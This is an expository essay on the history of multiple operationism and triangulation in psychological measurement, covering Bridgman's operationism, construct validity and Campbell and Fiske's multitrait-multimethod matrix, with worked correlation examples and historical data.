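# Multiple operationism and the origins of methodological triangulation

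## Constructs, measurements and operational definitions

Multiple operationism is the practice of measuring one psychological concept by several procedures that have different flaws. The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued for it in the 1950s and also called it methodological triangulation, after the way a surveyor locates a distant point by sighting it from two positions. Sociologists later used "triangulation" for several other things, and AI safety researchers now use it when behavioural tests of a model agree. Campbell was responding to a theory of measurement that psychologists had adopted from a physicist about twenty years earlier, and his proposal is hard to understand without it.

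### Measuring what nobody can see

Nobody can observe anxiety directly, but a psychologist can infer it from how many worries a student ticks on a questionnaire, how tense his friends say he seems, or how much his palms sweat when he hears that he has failed an exam. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, call such an attribute a construct, meaning one that a theorist postulates in people and expects to affect how they do on a test. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, use the word "trait" for the construct that a tester wants to measure and "method" for the procedure that produces the score. The tester hopes that the questionnaire, the friends' ratings and the sweat readings are three methods of measuring the same trait.

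The tester can use some arithmetic to check whether that hope is reasonable. Variance, the usual measure of how widely scores spread, is the average of the squared distances between each score and the mean. If five students score 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 on the questionnaire, the mean is 6 and the squared distances are 16, 4, 0, 4 and 16. These add up to 40, so the variance is 40/5, or 8. If all five students had scored 6, the variance would be zero, and the tester could not use the scores to tell which students were more anxious.

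Friends of the same students then rate how tense each student seems on a scale from 1 to 5. In the same order as before, the ratings are 2, 4, 1, 3 and 5, with a variance of 2. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. To calculate it, we multiply each student's distance from the average on one measure by the same student's distance on the other, average the five products (which gives 2), and divide by the square root of the product of the two variances (√(8 × 2) = 4). The correlation is .50. Correlations range from −1, where one score falls in exact step as the other rises, through 0, where the two have no straight-line relation, to 1.

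The square of the correlation between two measures is the share of variance they have in common. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test of creativity that correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, so the two share 16 per cent of their variance. If creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge, then at least 16 per cent of the creativity test's reliable variance (the part not due to chance) is irrelevant to creativity.

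Some irrelevant variance comes from luck, such as a bad night or a misread question, and some comes from the method. Campbell and Fiske treat every test as a union of a trait and a method, because the procedure itself makes people's scores differ, whatever the tester wanted to know. These differences are called method variance. For example, people who agree with almost any statement will look anxious on a questionnaire full of worries. Method variance can also come from raters. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike came across ratings of teachers in which intelligence correlated .63 with quality of voice. He thought this was far too high to be a fact about teachers and blamed a halo effect, in which a rater who thinks well of someone in one respect marks that person up in others. Campbell and Fiske point out that what counts as method depends on the tester's purpose. A psychologist who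 wants to study the habit of agreeing with statements will treat it as a trait.

Method variance is the reason to distinguish reliability from validity, which is the degree to which a measure captures the construct it is meant to measure. Both require agreement between measurements. For Campbell and Fiske, reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, such as giving the same questionnaire twice, while evidence of validity comes from agreement between attempts that use methods as different as possible. They see a continuum between the two, since methods can be more or less alike. For example, comparing one half of a questionnaire with the other involves slightly less similar methods than repeating the whole questionnaire, because the questions differ.

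Some invented figures show how much the two can differ. Suppose the questionnaire's variance is 100 units, of which 40 come from anxiety, 30 from the habit of agreeing and 30 from chance, with the three unrelated to each other. If the same people take it again a week later with their anxiety unchanged, the anxiety and the habit repeat but the chance part does not, so the two sets of scores correlate .70, which looks respectable. Now suppose sweat readings also have 40 units of anxiety in their 100, but the other 60 are unrelated to the habit of agreeing or to the chance part of the questionnaire scores. The questionnaire correlates only .40 with these readings, because the other .30 of the retest correlation came from the habit of agreeing.

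### Bridgman's rule

All of this assumes that anxiety exists independently of the questionnaire, which can capture it or miss it. The dominant theory of measurement in American psychology before Campbell had trouble accepting that assumption. The theory came from Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on high pressures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Bridgman reached pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him, where every known gauge broke down. He had to invent new ways of measuring pressure, and had reason to wonder what "pressure" meant where no instrument worked.

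Bridgman was also responding to Einstein. Physicists had assumed that two distant events either happen at the same time or do not, without asking how anyone would tell. Relativity showed that the answer depends on the observer's motion. In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) wanted to make sure that physics would never again suffer such a shock, so he defined concepts by the operations used to measure them. For a physicist, knowing what length is means knowing how to measure it, and nothing more: "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations." Psychologists came to call this doctrine operationism, and a definition that follows it an operational definition.

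Bridgman accepted that, under this rule, different operations define different concepts, and strictly each should have its own name. A person can measure the length of a house lot by laying a rod end over end. A surveyor with a large tract of land measures one base line, sights distant points from its two ends, and calculates the other distances from the angles. Bridgman calls the first length tactual and the second optical, since the surveyor relies on light travelling in straight lines and on Euclid's geometry. Physicists are justified in using one word for both only because, within experimental error, nobody has found a numerical difference. In psychology, the same rule makes anxiety measured by questionnaire, by sweating and by friends' ratings three separate concepts, with no general concept of anxiety beyond them.

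This rule is more reasonable than it sounds, because two instruments that share a label may measure different things, and Bridgman was right that somebody has to show that they don't. But psychologists adopted it for their own reasons. Green (1992), in *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*, traces its arrival to Herbert Feigl, a philosopher of the Vienna Circle who came to Harvard in 1930 and introduced the psychologist Edwin Boring and his students to the work of Bridgman, who also taught there. Behaviourists, who wanted psychology to study conduct that anyone could observe, were then in dispute with an older school that relied on introspection, in which people report on their own minds. Operational definitions suited the behaviourists because two laboratories that disagree about what hunger is can still agree on how many hours have passed since a rat last ate. Edward Tolman, an early convert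 at Berkeley, used that measure. In 1935, Boring's student S. S. Stevens promised that operationism would bring a revolution that made further revolutions impossible.

Bridgman did not welcome the behaviourists' use of his ideas. He thought that science ultimately depends on each person's private experience, which is nearly the opposite of what they wanted from him. By 1936 he had privately dissociated himself from Stevens, and at a 1953 symposium he said that he seemed to have created a Frankenstein.

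### What the rule costs

If a concept is defined as the operations used to measure it, nobody can ask whether those operations measure it well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this objection to the philosopher Donald Gillies, who argues that on the strictest reading, every method of measurement is valid by definition. An anxiety questionnaire, for example, would be valid even if most of its questions had nothing to do with anxiety in the ordinary sense, because "anxiety" would mean whatever the questionnaire measured.

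Tolman proposed to measure a rat's demand for food by how many times it would run across an electrified grid to reach some. Green objects that the count depends on how well the rat tolerates shock as well as on how hungry it is. Most people would find that objection sensible and would want a better experiment, but a strict operationist would have to reject it, because they define demand for food as crossing the grid.

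The critic L. J. Russell had seen a further difficulty by 1928, and it bears directly on triangulation. If a rod and a surveyor's angles measure two separate concepts, then it is no more remarkable that they give the same figure than that a thermometer in a man's mouth and a ruler across his chest should both read 37. Nor should it bother anyone if they give wildly different figures. Bridgman's rule thus takes away the evidential value of agreement and of disagreement together, and a method that depends on comparing measurements can't do without either. Bridgman himself sorted operations into better and worse ones, as Green notes, which is hard to make sense of unless there is something for them to be better at measuring. (The philosopher Carl Hempel later added the complaint that the rule would split science into an endless number of concepts. That is a serious worry for theory, though Russell's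 point seems to me the more damaging one here.)

The history of temperature shows that psychology stood to lose the ability to correct one measure of a construct with another. Cronbach and Meehl recount that the idea of temperature began with touch, because some things feel hotter than others. People accepted the mercury column at first because it roughly agreed with the hand. They then found that different observers got the same reading from it and that samples of one material melted at nearly the same point on its scale. Eventually a theory of moving particles explained why mercury expands with heat. By then people trusted the column over the hand. They had corrected their first measure with their second, which is possible only if both measure the same thing.

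Cronbach and Meehl used the term "construct validity" for what a tester has to establish when no single criterion or procedure fully defines the quality being measured. They imagine a test, X, that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The correlation needs no interpretation if X is used only to predict sweating. If someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, however, other explanations have to be considered. Perhaps X measures academic ambition, and ambitious students sweat when they fail. But X also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, .55 with how badly painful shocks disturb a person's thinking and .68 with an existing anxiety scale. It hardly correlates at all with social class or vocational aim, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. Cronbach and Meehl call the system of laws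 behind such an argument a nomological network. These laws connect the construct with observable things and with other constructs. Anxiety gets its meaning from its place in the network, and because psychologists know only some of the laws, they do not yet know precisely what anxiety is. Evidence of this kind can justify adopting a construct but cannot prove it correct. If two tests that should correlate do not, that result alone does not show whether the fault lies with one of the tests or with the idea of the construct.

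### One measure, many interpretations

By then, operationists had become less strict. Underwood (1957), in *Psychological research*, separates a psychologist's "literary" conception of something like anxiety from the operational definition, which is the test. In a passage that Campbell and Fiske quote, he warns that the psychologist's definition "may not at all measure the process he wishes to measure". This warning assumes that the process exists apart from the test, which a literal reading of Bridgman's rule does not allow. Campbell and Fiske thought Underwood's view realistic, but complained that he does not say how a psychologist would discover the mistake.

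Campbell (1916–1996) studied at Berkeley, where Tolman was one of the teachers who influenced him most. From 1953 to 1979 he worked at Northwestern University on social attitudes and the methods of social science. According to the biographical entry *Campbell, Donald Thomas*, he considered the practice of defining a scientific term by a single measurement "positivism's worst gift to the social sciences". Positivism was the philosophy that tried to ground all knowledge in observation.

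His reason was that a single measurement fits too many explanations. Campbell and Fiske compare it to looking with one eye, from a fixed spot, into the Ames room, a crooked chamber that appears rectangular from that spot. A vast range of six-sided shapes would produce the same pattern on the retina, so the viewer cannot tell from the pattern which shape the room has. They argue that data from any single operation likewise fit a "subinfinity" of concepts and combinations of concepts. A student with a high score on the anxiety questionnaire may be anxious. He may also agree with whatever he reads, want sympathy, or take "often" to mean once a month, or his score may reflect any mixture of these. Retesting him, or testing a thousand more students, with the same questionnaire will not separate these explanations, because they all predict the same scores.

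## Multiple operationism: several measures with different flaws

A viewer in the Ames room who opens the other eye sees the room from a second, slightly different position. Far fewer shapes could produce both views than could produce either one alone. Campbell and Fiske recommend the same remedy for measurement. They ask the psychologist to turn a private idea of anxiety into at least two procedures that are as different as possible. "Anxiety" then refers to whatever those procedures have in common that measures of other things lack.

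*Unobtrusive Measures* (Webb, Campbell and colleagues, 1966) defines multiple operationism more fully, as the use of several measures that a researcher supposes share the component that matters to the theory but have "different patterns of irrelevant components". An irrelevant component is any influence on a score other than the construct. For example, an anxiety questionnaire is also affected by the habit of agreeing with statements, friends' ratings by a halo effect, and sweat readings by the heat of the room. A calm student could still score high on all three if he agrees with everything, his friends think badly of him and the room is hot, but a high score on the questionnaire alone requires only the first of these.

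Giving the same questionnaire three times does not have this effect, because the habit of agreeing biases the answers each time. Webb and his co-authors had this in mind when they complained about interviews and questionnaires, which dominated social science at the time. They listed many faults in both, but objected mainly to researchers using them alone. They did not want to replace the interview, since every other method has biases too.

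Multiple operationism also departs from Bridgman's rule that two operations must give the same numbers before they can share a name. Campbell and Fiske ask only for "some convergence, not complete congruence". A correlation of .40 between a questionnaire and sweat readings could satisfy them, though physicists would reject that level of agreement between two rulers.

The psychologist R. C. Grace argued in 2001 that taking several measures repairs the faults of operationism. Green replied in *Operationism again* that it cannot repair Bridgman's version, which leaves no single concept for the measurements to converge on. Green agrees that experimenters should take several measures and objects only to the idea that a strict operationist could explain why. Webb and colleagues would probably not have minded this objection, because they wanted to keep the precision of carefully specified operations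 but drop the claim that those operations define the concept.

### What moves the needle

Their main example, from physics, is the galvanometer, which shows voltage or current by moving a needle. Gravity, inertia and friction also affect the needle, so instrument makers use a light needle, counterweight its point, set its axis in jewelled bearings and turn its swing at right angles to gravity. Enough of these refinements make the other influences very small, but never remove them entirely, and physicists have to investigate how well the needle tracks voltage.

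An instrument maker can do all this only because he knows what else affects the reading. Webb and colleagues point out that nobody has designed a social science measure with comparable knowledge, and that these measures pick up influences researchers have not yet noticed. Researchers can sometimes correct for a known flaw with arithmetic. For example, statisticians adjust unemployment figures for the season because winter puts construction workers out of work. But researchers cannot design out or subtract a flaw that nobody has identified. Combining measures is attractive for dealing with such flaws because researchers do not need to know everything that is wrong with each measure. They do need to know that the measures are not all wrong in the same way, which is hard to establish.

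### Where the word came from

Webb and colleagues wrote that the most persuasive evidence comes through "a triangulation of measurement processes", and accounts of the term often begin with that sentence. Bryman's encyclopedia entry *Triangulation* quotes it as "an early reference" and then discusses the sociologist Norman Denzin, who extended the idea in 1970. The term is older than both works, though some readers think that Webb and colleagues or Denzin coined it.

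Campbell and Fiske had already used the phrase "methodological triangulation" in 1959. It appears in a list of names for what they were proposing, next to "convergent operationalism", which they credit to the psychologist Wendell Garner and his colleagues, and "operational delineation", from a paper Campbell wrote in 1954. For "methodological triangulation" they cite Campbell's studies of leadership from 1953 and 1956. The citation does not prove that those exact words appear in the 1953 report, since authors sometimes give a new name to old work. It does show that the phrase was in print seven years before *Unobtrusive Measures*, and that Campbell traced the method back to 1953. (The practice is older than the name. The sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, for one, combined several methods in the 1890s.)

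Campbell and Fiske also quote Herbert Feigl, the philosopher who had introduced Harvard's psychologists to Bridgman's work. In 1958 Feigl wrote that "triangulation in logical space" fixes scientific concepts. He was thinking of concepts such as the positron or the unit of heredity, which scientists first described sketchily and then specified through their links to evidence that anyone could check. By then, Feigl no longer believed that a concept means only the operations used to test for it.

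Campbell's 1953 study of leadership among submarine officers is an awkward first example of triangulation. It compared officers' ratings of their own leadership with their subordinates' ratings of it, on 11 aspects of behaviour. If both groups were describing the same thing, an officer's self-rating on one aspect should correlate more strongly with his subordinates' rating of that aspect than with their ratings of any other. According to Campbell and Fiske, only one of the 11 aspects, recognition behaviour, met this standard. Its correlation was .29, which means the two sets of ratings shared about 8 per cent of their variance. For all 11, ratings of different aspects by the same people correlated at least as strongly as ratings of the same aspect by different people.

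This result is still useful, because a psychologist with only the officers' own ratings would have had a neat profile of each officer and no reason to doubt it. Dunn's encyclopedia entry *Campbell, Donald* connects triangulation with Campbell's wider view that knowledge grows when people test rival explanations and eliminate the ones that fail. If so, a second method is worth using whenever it could contradict the first, even if it doesn't. Webb and colleagues admit that attempts at multiple confirmation often give disappointing and inconsistent results, which are awkward to write up and difficult to publish. Published studies therefore probably overstate how often different methods agree.

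### Converging operations

Garner reached a similar idea through experiments on hearing. One way to build a scale of perceived loudness is to ask listeners to turn a tone down until it sounds half as loud. In *Some Statistical Aspects of Half-Loudness Judgments*, Garner (1952) had 18 observers do this at ten levels between 10 and 100 decibels, using two methods of adjustment. The level of the tone accounted for a quarter of the variance in how far they turned it down, while consistent differences between observers accounted for 35 per cent.

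In 1954, Garner investigated what half-loudness judgements depend on. Campbell and Fiske explain that results from a single method fitted two accounts. Listeners might be halving the distance in loudness, as asked, or they might be responding to the comparison tones on offer, for instance by choosing one near the middle of the selection. One procedure cannot separate these accounts, because every trial involves both a distance to halve and some set of tones. Garner used more than one procedure, and the results favoured the second account. Campbell and Fiske conclude that most of the variance came from the method, in this case the experimenter's choice of tones.

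Garner, Harold Hake and Charles Eriksen (1956) then gave the idea a general form, which they called converging operations. Operations converge if together they let an experimenter choose between explanations that any one of them would leave open. The three psychologists were writing about perception, where this problem is common. For example, people may take longer to recognise a taboo word flashed on a screen than an ordinary one. They might fail to see the word, which psychologists call perceptual defence, or they might see it perfectly well and hesitate to say it aloud. Flashing more taboo words would not show which explanation is right. An experimenter could instead teach people to say an ordinary word when they see the taboo one, and the taboo word when they see an ordinary one. If they are slow when the taboo word is on the screen, they probably have trouble seeing it, and if they are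 slow when they have to say it, they are probably hesitating to speak. The question was still unsettled nine years later, when *Converging Operations for Perceptual Defense* (Natsoulas, 1965) reviewed recent experimental attempts to answer it.

Campbell's 1954 paper applied similar reasoning to animal learning. Suppose a rat has learned to turn right in a maze to reach food. It may have learned either a movement or a place, and its success fits both. If the experimenter starts the rat from the opposite side, it should still turn right if it learned the movement, but left if it learned the place. Campbell used tests of this general kind, called transposition tests, to choose between rival accounts of what an animal has learned.

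Campbell and Fiske treat converging operations and multiple operationism as one idea, but converging operations require the researcher to know more in advance. Garner had a specific rival explanation in mind, as did Campbell in 1954, and each chose a procedure that would expose it. Someone who measures anxiety with a questionnaire, friends' ratings and sweat readings hopes that the variety will also protect against rival explanations nobody has thought of. That hope is more ambitious and is supported by weaker evidence.

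### The arithmetic of shared flaws

Some algebra shows how much variety can achieve. We can write a person's score on the first measure as

X₁ = T + M₁ + E₁

where T is the trait, M₁ is the part due to the method and E₁ is random error. The second measure gives X₂ = T + M₂ + E₂, and so on. M and E together make up the irrelevant component. Suppose that this component is unrelated to the trait and has the same variance, s², in every measure. Suppose also that the irrelevant components of any two measures have a correlation of r. If r is 0, no two measures share a flaw, and if r is 1, they all have exactly the same one.

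Now average k of these measures. The trait is in every score, so averaging leaves it alone. The variance of the averaged irrelevant components is the sum of k variances, each equal to s², and k(k − 1) covariances, each equal to rs², all divided by k². (A covariance is the average product of two sets of distances from the mean, before the division that turns it into a correlation.) This simplifies to

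error variance = s²(1 + (k − 1)r)/k

which is the same as rs² + (1 − r)s²/k. Adding measures shrinks the second term towards zero but does nothing to the first, so the error variance never falls below rs². The table gives the error variance as a multiple of s².

| Number of measures | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.625 |
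| 10 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.208 | 0.505 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

In the invented questionnaire from earlier, anxiety makes up 40 of the 100 units of variance. Half of the other 60 comes from the habit of agreeing, which returns at every retest, so the errors in any two rounds have a correlation (r) of 0.5. Averaging four rounds leaves 37.5 units of error, and anxiety then makes up 52 per cent of the variance in the average. Averaging four different methods, each with 40 units of anxiety and 60 of unrelated flaws, leaves only 15 units of error and raises anxiety's share to 73 per cent. Two such methods leave 30 units of error, the same amount that would remain after averaging an unlimited number of rounds of the questionnaire.

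Webb and colleagues illustrate the same point with a remark by the writer Prosser that anyone would believe dog tracks in the mud over the sworn testimony of a hundred witnesses that no dog had passed. If the witnesses' errors correlate .5, perhaps because they were all looking the same way, the hundred provide slightly less evidence than two independent witnesses. Webb and colleagues conclude that researchers should give a measure more weight if it is known to contain little extraneous variation and if its biases are unlike those of the other measures.

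Shared flaws also make measures agree more closely. The invented questionnaire correlated .70 with its own retest and only .40 with the sweat readings, so the questionnaire and its retest look like the better pair, even though their average measures anxiety less well. The researcher cannot tell from a correlation how much of the agreement comes from the trait. A correlation of .55 could arise because the trait accounts for 55 per cent of the variance in each measure and the flaws are unrelated. It could also arise if the trait accounts for 40 per cent and the flaws correlate .25, or even if neither measure captures the trait at all and their flaws correlate .55. Bryman warns that two sets of data may agree and both be flawed.

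### How anyone knows that the flaws differ

The formula needs a value for r, which researchers rarely know. In Webb and colleagues' definition, the measures are only "hypothesized" to share the relevant component, and they say that confidence in the result depends on a reasonable belief that the sources of error have different effects. But they also say that social science measures pick up influences nobody has identified. A psychologist who can't list everything that contaminates a questionnaire can't be sure that none of it also contaminates the sweat readings.

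Suppose she collects all her data in one week, when half of the students have exams. Those students tick more worries, seem more tense to their friends and sweat more. The three methods have little in common and agree closely about who is anxious, but much of that agreement comes from the exams. If she uses the results to judge who is anxious in general, she will mistake some students who are only anxious about their exams for generally anxious people.

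She can make some progress without a complete list of flaws. A habit of agreeing with statements can't affect sweat readings, so she can be confident that it does not explain why they correlate with the questionnaire. The timetable could still be a shared flaw. Campbell and Fiske accept that knowledge of this kind is partial. They write that independence is "a matter of degree", and a researcher can still learn something from two methods that overlap.

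Campbell and Fiske also suggest a way to estimate the overlap, which they develop into the multitrait-multimethod matrix. The psychologist uses the same two methods to measure a second trait that should be unrelated to anxiety, such as interest in music. If questionnaire scores for anxiety correlate with friends' ratings of musical interest, the two methods probably share something. In Campbell and Fiske's invented illustrative data, the correlations between different traits measured by different methods never fall below .10, and they suggest that this .10 may be method overlap. Agreement about anxiety would then count as evidence only to the extent that it exceeds this background level. They call this relative validity, and think it may be all that researchers can hope for in practice.

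They acknowledge that the check works only if the two traits really are unrelated. If anxious people tend to be less interested in music, and the two methods also share a flaw, the two effects could cancel out and give a correlation of zero. The psychologist would then wrongly conclude that her methods were independent. She needs to know something about the traits to judge the methods, and vice versa.

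This is circular, but people have escaped similar circles before. Long before anyone had a theory of heat, they compared thermometer readings with how warm things felt to the hand, and used each comparison to improve the next. Campbell and Fiske similarly see validation as part of a continuing effort to build better measures, in which researchers use each round of results to decide which methods to replace. For the first round, they advise choosing methods that researchers have no prior reason to suspect of sharing a flaw. Where the trait makes that impossible, they suggest varying the situation, the observer's role and the way of scoring. A psychologist who later suspects a particular shared flaw can test for it directly. If she suspects the effect of exams, for example, she could measure the same students again in a week without them. If the three methods no longer agree, exams probably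 caused the earlier agreement.

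## Convergent and discriminant validation: the multitrait-multimethod matrix

A psychologist who measures anxiety by questionnaire and by friends' ratings has only one correlation to interpret. If she also measures interest in music by the same two methods, she has four sets of scores and six correlations to compare. Campbell and Fiske arrange such correlations in a table they call a multitrait-multimethod matrix, which requires at least two traits and two methods. They use it to look for convergent validity, which is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait, and discriminant validity, which is evidence that a measure is distinct from measures of supposedly different traits.

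### The parts of the matrix

Campbell and Fiske explain the matrix with invented data for three unnamed traits, each measured by three methods. Trochim's *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* gives a more concrete example, an imagined study of sixth-grade pupils that measures self-esteem, self-disclosure (how readily a child confides in others) and locus of control (how far a child believes his own actions determine what happens to him). The pupils take a written test for each trait, and their teachers and parents rate them on all three. The table gives the correlations for the written tests and the teachers' ratings.

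| | Self-esteem, test | Self-disclosure, test | Locus of control, test | Self-esteem, teacher | Self-disclosure, teacher | Locus of control, teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-esteem, test | (.89) | | | | | |
| Self-disclosure, test | .51 | (.89) | | | | |
| Locus of control, test | .38 | .37 | (.76) | | | |
| Self-esteem, teacher | **.57** | .22 | .09 | (.93) | | |
| Self-disclosure, teacher | .22 | **.57** | .10 | .68 | (.94) | |
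| Locus of control, teacher | .11 | .11 | **.46** | .59 | .58 | (.84) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, because both the trait and the method are the same. The bold numbers are correlations between measures of the same trait by different methods, which Campbell and Fiske call the validity diagonal. The six numbers around them are correlations between different traits measured by different methods, such as self-esteem on the written test and self-disclosure in the teacher's opinion. The remaining correlations are between different traits measured by the same method, and they are .51, .38 and .37 for the written test and .68, .59 and .58 for the teacher.

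### The four criteria

The bold correlations show convergent validity if they are significantly different from zero (too large to attribute to chance) and large enough to make further study worthwhile, though Campbell and Fiske do not set a minimum. Values of .57, .57 and .46 meet both conditions.

Their other three criteria concern discriminant validity. A bold correlation should be higher than the other correlations in its row and column that compare the two methods. For self-esteem, the bold correlation is .57, well above the others, which are .22, .09, .22 and .11. A written test of self-esteem should agree better with the teacher's view of self-esteem than with her view of another trait. Campbell and Fiske admit that this requirement seems too obvious to need stating, but they found that published measures often fail to meet it.

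A measure should also correlate more strongly with a measure of the same trait by a different method than with measures of other traits by the same method. The written test of self-esteem narrowly passes, since it correlates .57 with the teacher's rating of self-esteem and .51 and .38 with the other two written tests. The teacher's rating of self-esteem fails, since it correlates .57 with the written test of self-esteem but .68 with her rating of self-disclosure and .59 with her rating of locus of control. Either of her other ratings of a child would predict her self-esteem rating better than the self-esteem test would. Campbell and Fiske thought this kind of failure was probably typical of research on individual differences.

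The last criterion is that the traits should be related in the same pattern whichever methods are used. Here self-esteem and self-disclosure are the most closely related pair on the written test (.51), in the teacher's ratings (.68) and across the two methods (.22). (Trochim says that this pair's correlation is about twice as large as the others throughout the matrix. That is true across these two methods, but on the written test it is .51 against .38 and .37.)

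The same table can reveal method variance. Self-esteem and self-disclosure correlate .51 when the written test measures both, but only .22 when the test measures self-esteem and the teacher rates self-disclosure. A real connection between the two traits would contribute to both figures, so it can't explain the difference. Campbell and Fiske attribute the difference to the shared method, provided that the measures are about equally reliable.

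We can check that condition with a standard correction for random error, which divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. The .51 becomes .51/√(.89 × .89), or .57, and the .22 becomes .22/√(.89 × .94), or .24. The gap hardly changes, so unreliable measurement did not cause it.

Parents' ratings show why the highest agreement is not always the best evidence. In the full matrix, teachers' and parents' ratings of self-esteem correlate at .67, compared with .57 for teachers' ratings and the written test. But teachers' and parents' ratings also correlate when they concern different traits. The four different-trait correlations used for comparison average .38 for teachers and parents, but only .16 for teachers and the test. Agreement on self-esteem therefore exceeds this average by .29 for teachers and parents, and by .41 for teachers and the test.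 Two adults who rate the same child may well share some bias that a written test does not.

### Why agreement needs a second trait

In 1959, published studies rarely contained a full matrix. Most reported either one trait measured by two methods or several traits measured by one method, and Campbell and Fiske complain that both kinds of partial matrix tend to hide how poor the measures are.

Their best example of several traits measured by one method comes from a 1957 study by Burwen and Campbell, who investigated whether people have a general attitude to authority. In interviews with 57 people, attitudes to fathers and bosses correlated .64, which on its own would suggest that they do. But attitudes to bosses and peers, who have no authority, correlated .76 in the same interviews. The researchers also measured these attitudes with a checklist of descriptive traits. Attitude to the father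 in the interview correlated only .19 with attitude to the boss on the checklist, and attitude to the boss in the interview correlated .08 with attitude to the father on the checklist. The two measures of attitude to the boss did not agree either, correlating −.10.

Measuring a single trait by two methods can also mislead. In a 1956 study of 166 people, Mayo compared peers' ratings of intelligence and effort with objective measures of both. The ratings correlated .46 with the objective measure for intelligence and .40 for effort, which most psychologists of the time would have been glad to report. But peers' ratings of intelligence also correlated .46 with the objective measure of effort. The two objective measures correlated only .10, so this was not because intelligent people worked much harder. Peers who were asked about intelligence seem to have judged effort just as much. If Mayo had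 measured only intelligence, he could not have seen this in his data.

Method variance can appear to confirm a theory. Suppose a theory predicts that trait A correlates with trait B but not with trait C. If a researcher measures A and B by questionnaire and C by observing behavior, the shared method alone could produce this result. Campbell and Fiske therefore want psychologists to test their measures before testing theories about how traits are related.

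Convergence is easier to establish than discrimination. Campbell and Fiske consider agreement between two clearly distinct methods enough to establish convergence, if the methods overlap little when they measure different traits. Nobody can show that a trait is distinct from every other trait, just as nobody can prove that some object does not exist. A psychologist can only show that her measure of trait A overlaps little with her measures of B and C, and she has no reliable basis for generalising to D. Campbell and Fiske give the example of social poise, which is probably easy to distinguish from an interest in art but also needs to be distinguished from leadership.

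The choice of comparison traits is therefore important. An unrelated trait, such as interest in music, helps to show whether the methods overlap. But it is easy to tell apart from anxiety, so a psychologist also needs a closely related trait, such as depression, to find out whether her questionnaire measures that trait instead.

### What the published data looked like

Campbell and Fiske collected every suitable matrix they knew of, and most of the results were poor. In data that Kelley and Krey published in 1934, schoolchildren rated each other on traits such as honesty and courtesy, and took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. Peers' ratings of honesty correlated .74 with their ratings of courtesy and .78 with their ratings of "school drive", but only .12 with honesty on the word-association test. Only one of the eight traits, school drive, correlated more highly across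 methods with itself than with other traits, and that correlation was .16.

Some of this was due to random error, since the word-association measure of honesty had a reliability of only .38. Correcting for that would raise the .12 to about .22. But the correlation between peers' ratings of honesty and courtesy would also rise, to about .91, so random error doesn't fully explain the measures' poor performance. The children may have rated their peers by how much they liked them.

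Method variance affects measures of animal behavior as well as human opinions. In 1937, Anderson measured hunger and thirst in rats with an activity wheel and with an obstruction box, which a rat has to cross to reach what it wants. The wheel's measures of hunger and thirst correlated .87 with each other, about as highly as each correlated with its own repeat (.83 for hunger and .92 for thirst). The wheel probably measured how much a rat likes to run. Its measure of hunger correlated .48 with the box's measure of hunger.

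A test can also fail because it correlates too highly with a test of something else. In 1936, Robert Thorndike examined the George Washington Social Intelligence Test, comparing its parts with those of a test of general mental alertness. Campbell and Fiske rearrange six of his variables into a matrix. They treat memory, comprehension and vocabulary as three methods, each of which measures both social intelligence and mental alertness. The three measures of social intelligence correlated with each other at .30, .23 and .31, an average of .28. Their average correlation with measures of mental alertness was higher, at .33, even when the methods differed. The test may have measured something useful, but these data did not support calling it a separate kind of intelligence.

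Campbell's ratings of submarine officers, in which only one of 11 aspects of leadership passed the comparison across methods, did little better.

Method variance depends partly on how researchers collect the data. A 1954 study by Borgatta of 125 people measured popularity and "expansiveness", a person's reputation for liking others or tendency to express liking for them. The two traits correlated .84 when observers watched a group discussion and rated both in one sitting. They correlated .47 when group members did a separate task for each trait, naming their own friends for one and guessing other people's choices for the other. The same people supplied both scores in each case, but separate tasks seem to have reduced the overlap.

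### The clinical psychologists

The best data Campbell and Fiske could find came from an assessment of first-year clinical psychology students that Kelly and Fiske had published in 1951. Each student rated 22 traits in himself and in the three teammates he had lived with for six days. Staff rated the students on the same traits. The researchers lost four cases to clerical errors, which left 124 men. The three methods produced 66 sets of scores and 2,145 correlations.

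Raters agreed well about assertiveness. Ratings correlated .71 between staff and teammates, .48 between staff and the students themselves, and .46 between teammates and the students. Agreement was poor for other traits, such as self-centredness, where students' self-ratings correlated −.07 with their teammates' ratings.

Agreement between staff and the other raters is weaker evidence than it looks, because the staff had seen the students' self-ratings and the teammates' ratings before giving their own. Campbell and Fiske presume that this influenced the staff little, since the staff had so much other information, but they rely mainly on the comparison between teammates' ratings and self-ratings.

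For each trait and each pair of methods, they compared the validity correlation with 42 correlations between that trait and other traits. If the trait's label meant nothing, about half of the 42 should be higher than the validity correlation. A trait with 10 or fewer higher correlations did better than chance at the .001 level, a result that luck would produce less than once in a thousand times. Thirteen of the 22 traits, including assertiveness, cheerfulness and anxiety, reached this level for all three pairs of methods.

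Campbell and Fiske rightly call this sign test crude. It treats the 42 comparisons as independent evidence, but they all involve the same trait, and many of the other traits are related, so one unusual set of ratings could affect several comparisons. The test also doesn't measure how strongly the methods agree. For the most successful traits, agreement between teammates and students ranged from .31 to .46, so the two methods shared at most about a fifth of their variance.

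Even the successful traits had exceptions. Students' ratings of their own assertiveness correlated .48 with their teammates' ratings of how talkative they were, which was higher than the correlation between self-ratings and teammate ratings of either assertiveness (.46) or talkativeness (.43). In the full matrix, Campbell and Fiske found that no trait's correlations across methods were consistently higher than its correlations with other traits rated by the same person.

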